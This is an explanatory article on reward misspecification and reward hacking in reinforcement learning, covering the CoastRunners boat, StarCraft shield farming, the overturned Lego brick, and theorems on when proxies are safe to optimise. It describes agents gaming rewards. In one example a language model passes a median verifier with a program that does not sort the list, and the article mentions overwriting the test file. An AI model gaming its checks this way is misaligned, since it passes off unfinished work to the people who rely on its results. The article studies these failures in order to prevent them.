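# Semantic misalignment between proxy rewards and intended tasks in reinforcement learning

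## Reward functions, proxies and what a designer means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers have used it to build a program that beat a champion at Go, to control plasma in fusion reactors and to teach language models mathematics and coding. In each case somebody had to choose the rule that gives out the reward. That rule stands in for what its designer wants, but it can leave out something the designer cared about. As a program gets better at collecting such a reward, it gets better at the wrong task. Semantic misalignment, as the term is used here, is a difference in meaning between the reward and the designer's intent that remains even when the reward code runs exactly as written.

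### How the learning works

The learner is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. The environment then produces a new state and a single number, the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the reward. In a boat-racing game, the state might be the positions and speeds of the boats, the actions would be steering and throttle, and the reward would be points. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will choose each action in any given state.

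Good moves often pay off late, so the agent has to look further than the next reward. What it tries to maximise is the *return*, meaning all the reward still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward received immediately. Because returns usually depend partly on chance, the best policy is the one with the highest average return.

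Training looks for that policy by repetition. The agent tries things, and the learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they brought more reward than usual and less likely if they brought less. In the simplest version there are no states, only a choice between actions. The algorithm keeps a preference score $H$ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. After the agent tries action $A$ and receives reward $R$, the algorithm applies the update

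$$H(A) \leftarrow H(A) + \alpha\,(R - \bar{R})\,(1 - \pi(A))$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward so far, $\pi(A)$ is the current probability of choosing $A$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The scores of the other actions move the opposite way. Real systems use far more elaborate algorithms, but they share one feature with this one: what the designer wanted appears nowhere in the formula, except so far as $R$ expresses it.

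### The boat that did not finish the race

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people understand the point of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

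The game score was the *proxy reward*, the reward used in training. The *intent* was for the boat to finish the race and meet conditions that nobody stated, such as not catching fire. Theorists add a third notion, the *true reward*, which is a reward function that would rank every possible way of playing exactly as the designer would. They use it to reason about the problem, but designers can rarely write one down to train on.

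Clark and Amodei write that they assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. The assumption was reasonable for human players who are trying to win. Such players pass the targets on the way round, so a high score is a fair sign that they raced well. But training used the score to choose among all policies, including ones that hardly any human player would bother with.

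As a hypothetical example, treat a whole run as one action and suppose the agent can either race, which earns 100 points, or circle, which earns 120. It starts out equally likely to do either, so the average is 110 points, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the agent circles, it earns 10 points more than average, and the update raises the policy's score for circling by 0.05 and lowers its score for racing by the same amount. If it races, it earns 10 points less than average, and the update makes the same two changes. Either way, the probability of circling rises from 50% to about 52.5%, and more runs push it towards 100%.

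DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*. Designers add such bonuses for intermediate steps because a reward given only at the finish can come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Shaping is known to leave the best policy unchanged if each state has a fixed value and the bonus for each move is the new state's value minus the old state's, with an adjustment for discounting. Apart from that adjustment, the bonuses then add up to zero when the agent returns to where it started. Targets that reappear break this condition because the agent collects the points again on every lap.

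Even a small proxy reward for an intermediate state can lead an agent to avoid the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$ but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. Suppose the proxy also rewards being in an intermediate state, and an agent that stays there averages $M/20$ per step. The reward for reaching the goal averages less than this over the long period that follows, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays in the intermediate state and never goes to the goal. The paper proves this for one constructed case, and raises as further questions whether real proxies typically confuse means with ends and whether the damage in real environments is as severe.

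### The argument, premise by premise

The boat example involves only one agent in one game. The general argument has four premises and a conclusion, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

1. Intent is richer than any reward function written for it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, give the example of a cleaning robot. Its designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. A reward for minimising visible clutter leaves the robot free to hide things under tables. Research on rewards learned from human judgement tests this premise, since it replaces the written rule with people's verdicts and asks whether anything still goes missing.

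2. The proxy agrees with intent on the behaviour the designer has in mind. If it did not, the designer would notice and rewrite it. Studies of how people design rewards, and of how well automatic checks catch mistakes, test this premise.

3. Training searches beyond that behaviour. Simulator experiments test this by raising the *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard training pushes the proxy up through more steps, a larger model or more samples, and recording what the agent then does.

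4. Somewhere in that wider range there is behaviour that earns more proxy reward than the intended behaviour and is worse by the designer's own lights, and training can reach it. Theorems address when such behaviour must exist.

Training therefore finds and reinforces behavior that the proxy rewards but the designer did not intend. Simulator experiments test this directly where researchers know the intended objective, and records of frontier models provide evidence on whether it happens in systems that people use. Experiments that separate reward error from other causes test whether it produces the behavior.

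Short statements of the argument tend to omit premise 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A proxy can differ from the designer's intent in many cases without doing harm if the behaviour in all of those cases earns low proxy reward. The boat went wrong because behaviour in the lagoon, where the proxy and the intent differed, earned more reward than racing and was easy to find by chance.

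Premise 3 by itself describes what makes reinforcement learning worth using. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, a move that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind as saying that players were so shocked they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Like the boat, AlphaGo went well beyond anything its designers had in mind, but it was rewarded for winning, which was what they meant it to do. A designer who restrains the search to prevent exploits therefore also gives up some discoveries.

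Premise 1 is also too strong as it stands, because some tasks, such as Go, have a goal that fits in one line of code. The premise is much more plausible for tasks such as cleaning a house or helping a customer, which have many unstated conditions that depend on the situation. Reinforcement learning also usually assumes the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Some researchers in the field regard this as a dogma. If the hypothesis is false, some intents have no true reward, and any reward function for them would leave something out.

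Clark and Amodei's suggestions for the boat mostly avoid writing the reward function by hand. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. People could rate its runs, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could learn from many similar games what a "common sense" reward would be. Clark and Amodei note that if a neural network supplies the reward in this last approach, it may give high reward in odd regions that match no reasonable goal. Premise 1 could then apply to the learned function, which would fall short of the designer's intent as the written one did.

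### What "semantic" adds, and the other names

The score counter in CoastRunners awarded points for targets and added them up correctly, so its code had no bug to fix. The fault lay in what the score meant, where the meaning of a reward function is the order in which it ranks behaviours. The score ranked endless circling above finishing the race, whereas its users preferred finishing. Whether reward code computes what its author had in mind is a different question, with different remedies.

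A survey of the problem in language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), puts the same idea in symbols. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true reward for output $y$ in situation $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ the proxy. Misspecification occurs whenever $\tilde{r}$ fails to preserve the order of preference that $r^*$ gives. The survey also defines a "proxy gap",

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

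but of the two definitions the one about order is the better guide. A proxy that is exactly twice the true reward has a gap wherever the true reward is not zero, and yet the same policies come out best. Nor is every departure from the designer's goal a mistake. An agent with little computing power or little time to learn sometimes gets closer to the goal if the designer rewards it for something else.

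The literature has no single name for these problems. *Reward misspecification* is the defect in the reward function. *Reward hacking* is the resulting behaviour, in which an agent scores well on the proxy but does badly by the designer's intent. *Specification gaming*, the term that researchers at DeepMind favour, generally means the same thing, though usage varies. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, extend it to cover the exploitation of bugs in a simulator. They treat *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, as a separate failure, though they concede that it can be hard to tell from reward hacking in particular cases.

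### Where the argument comes from

The worry predates reinforcement learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, considered a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what a country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He compared such machines to fairy-tale magic that grants wishes literally, and warned that the purpose we put into a machine had better be the one we really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener was writing about machines too fast for people to interrupt, a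 condition that later retellings often drop and that did not hold for OpenAI's researchers, who could watch their boat and change its reward.

Two publications from 1975 made the corresponding point about people. The management scholar Steven Kerr, in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, collected cases such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People game a target because they respond to incentives, but in training, the search for higher reward can produce the same effect even if the agent doesn't understand the target. *Reward Hacking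 in the Era of Large Models* describes how high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but further optimisation moves into unfamiliar territory, where superficial features dominate the score.

The modern research programme took shape with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published six months before the boat post. The paper lists five practical problems that could lead to accidents and groups them by origin. Only two of them, reward hacking and harmful side effects, come from having the wrong objective function. A third arises when the right objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. The other two, unsafe exploration and failure under changed conditions, come from what happens during learning.

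## How a wrong objective differs from a bug in the reward code

A designer decides what to reward and perhaps writes that down. Someone then turns the decision into code, which reads the state of an environment that someone else may have built. A fault at any of these steps can produce an agent that collects reward without doing the task. The resulting behavior can look the same, but each kind of fault takes different evidence to detect and a different change to fix.

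### Where the chain can break

Some implementation bugs in reward code crash the program. For example, code that uses an undefined variable will crash when that line runs, and the error message usually points to the line. Other bugs let the code run but make it compute something different from the reward its author specified, for instance by adding a penalty instead of subtracting it. These bugs produce no error message, but a programmer can catch them with a *unit test*, a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer.

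An environment bug is a fault in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues recount how OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The seekers learned to climb on top of a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground. The reward for finding hiders was the one the researchers wanted, so no test of the reward code would have failed, and someone had to watch a replay to find the bug.

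Reward code can also work exactly as written, in an environment without bugs, and still reward the wrong thing. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles from a strategy game in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. Its designers rewarded damage to enemy units' hit points or shields. One of the game's races has shields that regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that agents who could have finished off these enemies repeatedly let them recover and then damaged them again. The code counted the damage correctly, and regenerating shields are a normal part of StarCraft. Someone watching a replay could see this cycle, but would recognize it as a fault only if they knew that the agents were meant to defeat the enemy.

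| Fault | What exposes it | What repairs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code crashes | An error message | Correcting the code | An undefined variable |
| Reward code computes the wrong thing | A unit test based on the written description | Correcting the code | A flipped sign |
| The environment allows an impossible or forbidden route | A replay of the agent's behaviour | Changing the simulator or its rules | Surfing on boxes |
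| Reward code faithfully computes a wrong objective | A judgement about what the designer wanted | Changing what earns reward | Letting shields regrow |

### Checking the code and checking the specification

Software engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks a program against its specification, from *validation*, which checks the specification against what people need. The StarCraft reward would pass verification because it was programmed correctly, but it would fail validation, so more careful programming would not have helped.

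In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three kinds of specification in machine learning. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants. The *design specification* is the blueprint engineers use to build the system, such as its reward function. The *revealed specification* is the one that best describes what the system ends up doing. For OpenAI's racing boat, the ideal specification was to finish quickly without crashing, the design specification was the game score, and the revealed specification was to circle the lagoon hitting targets. The mismatch was between the ideal and design specifications, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward is correct and the mismatch is between the design and revealed specifications. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses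 nearly the same levels: the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does.

These schemes have no separate category for a bug in the reward code. If the design specification is whatever reward function training uses, a typo in the code changes the specification, and the result counts as a badly chosen objective. To distinguish a bug from a wrong objective, we have to split the design specification into a description and the code meant to implement it. Verification then checks the code against the description, and validation checks the description against what the designer wants.

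### A flipped sign

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report an accident that belongs clearly on the side of bugs. They were training a language model at OpenAI to continue pieces of text in a positive tone. People judged samples of its writing, and a reward model learned from their judgements to give a score $r(x,y)$ to a continuation $y$ of a text $x$. Training then maximised

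$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the original model and $\beta$ is a weight. The second term, known as a KL penalty, lowers the reward when the model drifts away from the original, which wrote natural English.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. A flipped reward normally leads to gibberish, they explain, but this bug reversed the KL penalty as well. What followed makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole of $R$. On its own it would give

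$$-r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

which rewards bad ratings and also rewards drifting away from natural English. If the penalty's own sign flips as well, the total becomes

$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

and training looks for the worst-rated text that still reads naturally. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The paper calls this "maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to stop the process, like the cord that lets workers at a Toyota factory halt the production line.

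The mistake was clear from comparing OpenAI's code with its description, without thinking hard about what OpenAI wanted. Texts that people rated highly were supposed to get more reward, but the code gave them less. A unit test with one well-rated and one badly rated text would have failed, and restoring the signs fixed the bug. Bugs can also be serious, since this one produced worse output than most wrong objectives do.

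The same paper also describes a wrong objective. In a second task, the model learned to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The researchers wanted it to use some wording from the source without only copying. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy, but didn't mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and raters still preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers concluded that the raters had not been judging the kind of quality the researchers had intended, and that their own quality control had failed to catch this.

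No unit test could have caught the model's copying, and it is debatable whether the copying was bad. Of 60 copied summaries checked for accuracy, 55 contained only statements that the source supported, compared with 31 of 60 from a version of the model that paraphrased more. A newspaper that cared most about accuracy might prefer the model that copied.

### An overturned brick

Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another within 7.5 seconds. Rewarding only the finished stack did not work, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks anything. They added shaping rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for stacking it. The code could not observe a grasp directly, so it checked whether the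 brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which they wrote "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

In one of their attempts, the agent turned the brick over instead of grasping it and still collected the grasping reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The post reads as if a higher face earned more, but a co-author corrected this in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appears. The agent received a fixed reward once the face was more than 3 cm up.

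A simplified Python version, written for illustration, shows how such a reward passes a test. It assumes a brick 4 cm tall.

```python
from math import cos, radians

BRICK_HEIGHT = 4  # cm

def bottom_face_height(centre, tilt):
    """Height of the middle of the bottom face above the table, in cm."""
    return centre - BRICK_HEIGHT / 2 * cos(radians(tilt))

def grasp_reward(centre, tilt):
    """0.25 if the bottom face is at least 3 cm above the table, else 0."""
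    return 0.25 if bottom_face_height(centre, tilt) >= 3 else 0.0

def test_grasp_reward():
    assert grasp_reward(centre=2, tilt=0) == 0.0     # standing on the table
    assert grasp_reward(centre=10, tilt=0) == 0.25   # held in the air
```

The test passes. When the brick stands on the table, its centre is 2 cm up and its bottom face is at 0 cm. When the arm holds it with its centre at 10 cm, the bottom face is at 8 cm. The state that nobody thought to test is an upside-down brick on the table:

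```python
grasp_reward(centre=2, tilt=180)   # returns 0.25
```

The centre is still at a height of 2 cm, but the bottom face now points upwards at 4 cm, so the agent receives the reward.

A more thorough tester might have included the overturned brick and still missed the problem. According to the description in the code, the reward is 0.25 whenever the bottom face is at least 3 cm up. A tester working from that description would expect 0.25 for the overturned brick, and the code would pass. Only a tester who knew that the reward was supposed to detect a grasp would expect 0.

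Whether the original mistake was a bug therefore depends on which description is the specification. Popov and colleagues attribute the mistake to "the wrong reference point on the brick", which sounds like a bug. Their list of rewards specifies a brick at least 3 cm above the table, and a brick lying upside down on the table is not above it in any ordinary sense, so the code doesn't implement that description. If the specification instead names the brick's bottom face, the code implements it correctly and the mistake is in the specification, although the arm behaves the same way.

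Measuring from the brick's lowest point would stop the flip, but an arm that threw the brick into the air would still briefly earn the reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of the finished stack would include the red brick's top face being above its bottom face, and its bottom face lining up with the top of the blue brick. They add that it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

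Popov's team ran into two other failures that had nothing to do with the reference point. Some agents gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Others held the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The reward function in this second case may have ranked the behaviours correctly, since stacking earned four times as much as holding. But the first moves towards stacking earned less than continuing to hold the brick, and training makes such moves less likely. The arm learned the full task only after the team added rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached its place on the stack. So a reward function can need changing even when its best policy is the intended one.

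### Reward code written by language models

Since 2023 several groups have used language models to write reward functions, and their results show that the two kinds of error respond differently to automatic repair. In *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote Python reward functions for agents in the game Minecraft. The paper distinguishes *syntax errors*, such as misunderstanding the format of an input, from *semantic errors*, such as misunderstanding the task or ignoring a feature of the game. GPT-4 reviewed each function for both kinds of error, up to three times. If the code crashed during play, the system sent the error message back to GPT-4 so that it could fix the code.

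This review missed some semantic errors, which GPT-4 found only when it read records of failures by agents trained on the reward. One reward for a diamond search encouraged the agent to keep moving, and the agent stepped back and forth on the spot. GPT-4 rewrote the code to favour places the agent had not visited. Agents also kept dying in lava, so the next version penalised lava that stayed in view. The agent avoided this new penalty by looking up or down until the lava was out of sight, which left it unable to search. A third revision restricted how far it could look up or down, and after that it turned aside and carried on. Each version ran and did what its comments described.

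*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that checks reward code for bugs separately from checking for a wrong objective. It first runs each new reward function briefly to catch undefined variables, mismatched data types and similar faults. With the GPT-4 model of the time, such faults affected 12% of CARD's functions, 48% of those from Text2Reward, an earlier method, and 6% of those from a method in which the model only set weights for functions that people had written. If a function fails, CARD discards it and has the model generate another. Sun and colleagues point out that sending the error message back for correction is risky, because the model may change the logic of the reward to remove the error, which can introduce a wrong objective.

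CARD's other check concerns what the reward function prefers. It takes recorded runs that succeeded or failed at the task and asks whether the reward function ranks every success above every failure:

$$\min_{\tau \in \text{successes}} \bar{r}(\tau) \;>\; \max_{\tau \in \text{failures}} \bar{r}(\tau)$$

Here $\bar{r}(\tau)$ is the discounted reward from run $\tau$ divided by its number of steps. Without this division, a long failure could collect more total reward than a success, since successful runs often end early. In practice, the system accepts a reward function if a large enough share of the comparisons come out right. This automatic check requires a label for success and a set of runs to compare, both of which come from outside the reward code. The CoastRunners score would have passed if all the recorded failures had been boats that got stuck, but not if the set had included a boat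 that circled in the lagoon.

Researchers in optimisation modelling, where no agent learns anything, draw the same distinction. They turn a plain-language description, such as a delivery company's routes and costs, into a mathematical problem that a standard solver can handle. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an error syntactic if the code fails to run or the solver finds that no solution is possible. They call it semantic if the solver returns an answer to a problem that doesn't match the description. Semantic errors were more common on a benchmark of industrial problems. A language model given three rounds to reflect on and revise its output corrected 66.7% of the syntactic errors and 21.4% of the semantic ones.

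SemOPT's remedy is a second model that scores how faithfully code matches the problem. Zhou and colleagues trained it on programs that run, sorted by whether they return the known correct answer. Using this model to choose among candidate programs gave 64.3% accuracy on the industrial benchmark, compared with 59.5% for the strongest alternative. They generated the programs with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, so stronger models would probably solve more of the problems. The training method also needs problems with known answers, which someone designing a reward for a new task does not have.

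"Semantic error" in this literature is broader than semantic misalignment and covers nearly any code that runs but is wrong. The flipped sign at OpenAI was plainly an implementation bug, but it would count as a semantic error because the program did not crash. Conversely, if a model misreads a problem and writes constraints that contradict each other, SemOPT classes the error as syntactic because the solver reports it. These papers sort errors by whether software detects them, which helps in building automatic repair but doesn't separate bad code from a bad description. The 21.4% may therefore include some ordinary coding mistakes.

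### Where the line blurs

A wrong objective also counts as a bug under the definition that DeepMind (2019) gives from a programmer's point of view, "any behaviour that is inconsistent with the specification, i.e. the intended functionality". The boat's circling was a bug in this sense, since nobody intended it. But the definition equates the specification with the intended functionality, and in the cases above the two differ. A unit test can find errors in the reward code but not a wrong objective, even if both are called bugs.

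Dharna and colleagues sort their anecdotes into flawed rewards and flawed environments, but they call the line between them "necessarily fuzzy" because the two together specify the task. In another StarCraft experiment, reward rose steadily and training seemed to be going well, but the agents had learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently for them. The researchers changed the rules at the edge of that area, so Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a flawed environment. They say they would have classified it as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for handing over control. In the hide-and-seek project, some hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it across an endless plain. The researchers both enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it, so the case fits either category.

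Sorting faults by how they are repaired puts the same fault in different categories depending on which repair someone later chooses. Some faults also have several causes that must occur together. An agent playing Pokémon Red received a reward whenever the screen looked new, to encourage exploration. It stayed in the first town looking at animated water and flowers, because their changing pixels kept producing new screens. Dharna and colleagues identify three causes: the reward for novelty, the animations, and the agent's use of raw pixels as input. Removing any one of them would have stopped this behaviour. The agent's developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then moved on from the town.

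Krakovna and colleagues argue that bugs in simulators are specification problems too. A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the fault was a false assumption about the simulator's physics, of a kind that designers may not realize they are making. This argument is persuasive about where such faults come from, but less helpful about how to repair them. Correcting the simulator's physics leaves a good reward in place, whereas no correction to StarCraft would have made damage to regrowing shields a good measure of victory.

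A set of unit tests can itself serve as a reward, and then the categories run together most easily. Suppose a language model earns reward for writing a program that finds the median, the middle value of a list of numbers. The *verifier*, the program that decides whether an answer earns reward, runs two tests:

```python
assert median([1, 2, 3]) == 2
assert median([4, 7, 9]) == 7
```

The model submits a program that returns whatever number stands in the middle position:

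```python
def median(numbers):
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

Suppose a verifier checks median programs on two lists, and a model submits a program that returns the middle element without sorting. The program passes because both lists happen to be in order, but for the list 3, 1, 2 it would return 1, when the median is 2. If the description of the reward was "reward programs that compute the median", the verifier fails to implement it, which is an implementation bug. If the description was "reward programs that pass these two tests", the verifier implements it correctly and the objective is wrong. If the model had instead earned its reward by overwriting the test file, the fault would be in the environment, which allowed the change.

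Adding an unordered list to the tests would catch this program. But a program can also store the expected answer to every tested list and return nonsense for all others, so every finite set of tests has some wrong program that passes it. More tests make the reward harder to exploit, but passing them never guarantees that a program computes the median. A formal proof could cover every possible list, but somebody would still have to decide what a user wants when a list has an even number of entries and no single middle value.

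Whether a fault is a bug or a wrong objective depends on how the code relates to a written description of it, so it can't be determined from the agent's behaviour alone. A practical test is whether a competent engineer who knows nothing about the project's purpose could find the fault by comparing the code with its description. That engineer could find the flipped sign. They could not find the fault in the StarCraft reward, because a description that calls for damage to shields doesn't show that the designers cared about winning. For the brick and the median, the answer depends on how the description was worded. If nobody wrote a description, there may be no fact about which kind of fault it was.

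The line between a wrong objective and a bug also shifts as people write down more of what the task requires. Once someone has recorded that an overturned brick must earn no reward, a unit test can check for it, and any recurrence of the fault is an ordinary bug. Such tests cannot check for conditions that nobody has thought of yet.

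## What theorems say about when a proxy is safe to optimise

A reward can omit a lot and still lead an agent to do what its designer wants. Theorists have tried to establish which omissions are harmless by defining both the proxy and the true reward as mathematical functions and working out what happens to the true reward when an agent maximises the proxy. Their results bear mainly on premise 4 of the argument, the claim that training can reach behaviour that scores higher on the proxy but that the designer does not prefer.

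### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set the strictest standard. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's average returns under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and an agent can keep improving its proxy return without ever losing true return.

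Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher on the proxy by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the true reward is lower, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, provided that the robot always cleans a given room or never does. Any gain in proxy reward then means at least one more clean room, and the robot can lose at most the kitchen, so the true reward can't fall.

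The proxy is no longer safe to optimise once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans only the kitchen, which earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, it averages 0.5 on both, so the proxy return rises while the true return falls.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions where an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return from it. Doubling the true reward gives a safe proxy because the ranking stays the same, but leaving out part of the true reward does not if the omission changes the ranking.

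The proof rests on the fact that return is linear in how often the agent does each thing. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

so a policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Start from a policy that gives every action some probability. Small changes to its probabilities can move its visit counts a little way in every direction that the environment permits. For each reward function, half of these directions raise the return and the opposite half lower it. If the two halves differ between the proxy and the true reward, some direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, and a small step that way gives a hackable pair of policies. The halves must therefore coincide. Since returns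 are linear, two rewards that agree about every small step from one policy agree about all policies.

For example, suppose a proxy gives 1 point for each visit to place A, and the true reward gives 1 point for each visit to A or B. If the agent replaces two visits to B with one visit to A and one elsewhere, it gains a point of proxy reward and loses a point of true reward.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only the policies that a good learning algorithm would produce, whether that means policies within some small distance of the best proxy return or policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. This is because both sets leave room for a small step in every direction.

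The exception is a finite set of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. If at least two policies in the set behave differently, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually changing the reward into its opposite produces such a partner. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so at the first tie the new reward differs from the original without reversing any of its rankings. A computer can store only finitely many policies, so strictly speaking the exception always applies. But it guarantees very little, because the safe proxy may differ from the true reward only in treating two policies as equal.

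### Proxies that leave out something valued

A proxy counts as hackable if it can mislead at all, even if the harm is tiny. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when the loss becomes unlimited. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's proxy counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so lowering one always frees some of that resource to raise another.

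Suppose a town can spend up to 10 million on roads and parks. If it spends $x$ million on roads and $y$ million on parks, the true value to its residents is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each further million spent on either is worth less than the one before. The proxy is $\ln x$, which counts only the roads. The town begins by spending 4 million on each.

| Roads $x$ | Parks $y$ | Proxy $\ln x$ | True value $\ln x + \ln y$ |
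|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.79 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The first step spends the unspent 2 million, and both the proxy and the true value rise. After that, more money for roads has to come from parks. Moving 2 million from parks to roads brings the true value back to where it started, and moving nearly all the rest drives it far lower, while the proxy rises at every step. Someone who watched only the first step would have good evidence that the proxy worked.

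Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results about this pattern. The first is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. That level might be tolerable. If the law required the town to spend at least 3 million on parks, the process would end at 7 million for roads and 3 million for parks, with a true value of 3.04, which is better than the start. The town would end up worse off only if the legal minimum were below 2 million.

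Their main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. The condition is that, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states at least that good is *compact*. Here this means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Conversely, where the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that an agent can maximise without this guaranteed loss.

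Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet the condition. Without diminishing returns, the result can fail. For example, if the town's residents valued roads and parks at a constant and equal rate, so that the true value was $x + y$, moving money from parks to roads would not make them worse off.

The model suits cases in which the omitted goods compete with the rewarded ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply it to a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, which all share users' limited attention. In their calculation, total value eventually falls below its starting level whichever two of the four the proxy includes. The model fits a cleaning robot less clearly. If breaking a vase doesn't help the robot clean faster, maximising the proxy gives it no reason to break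 the vase.

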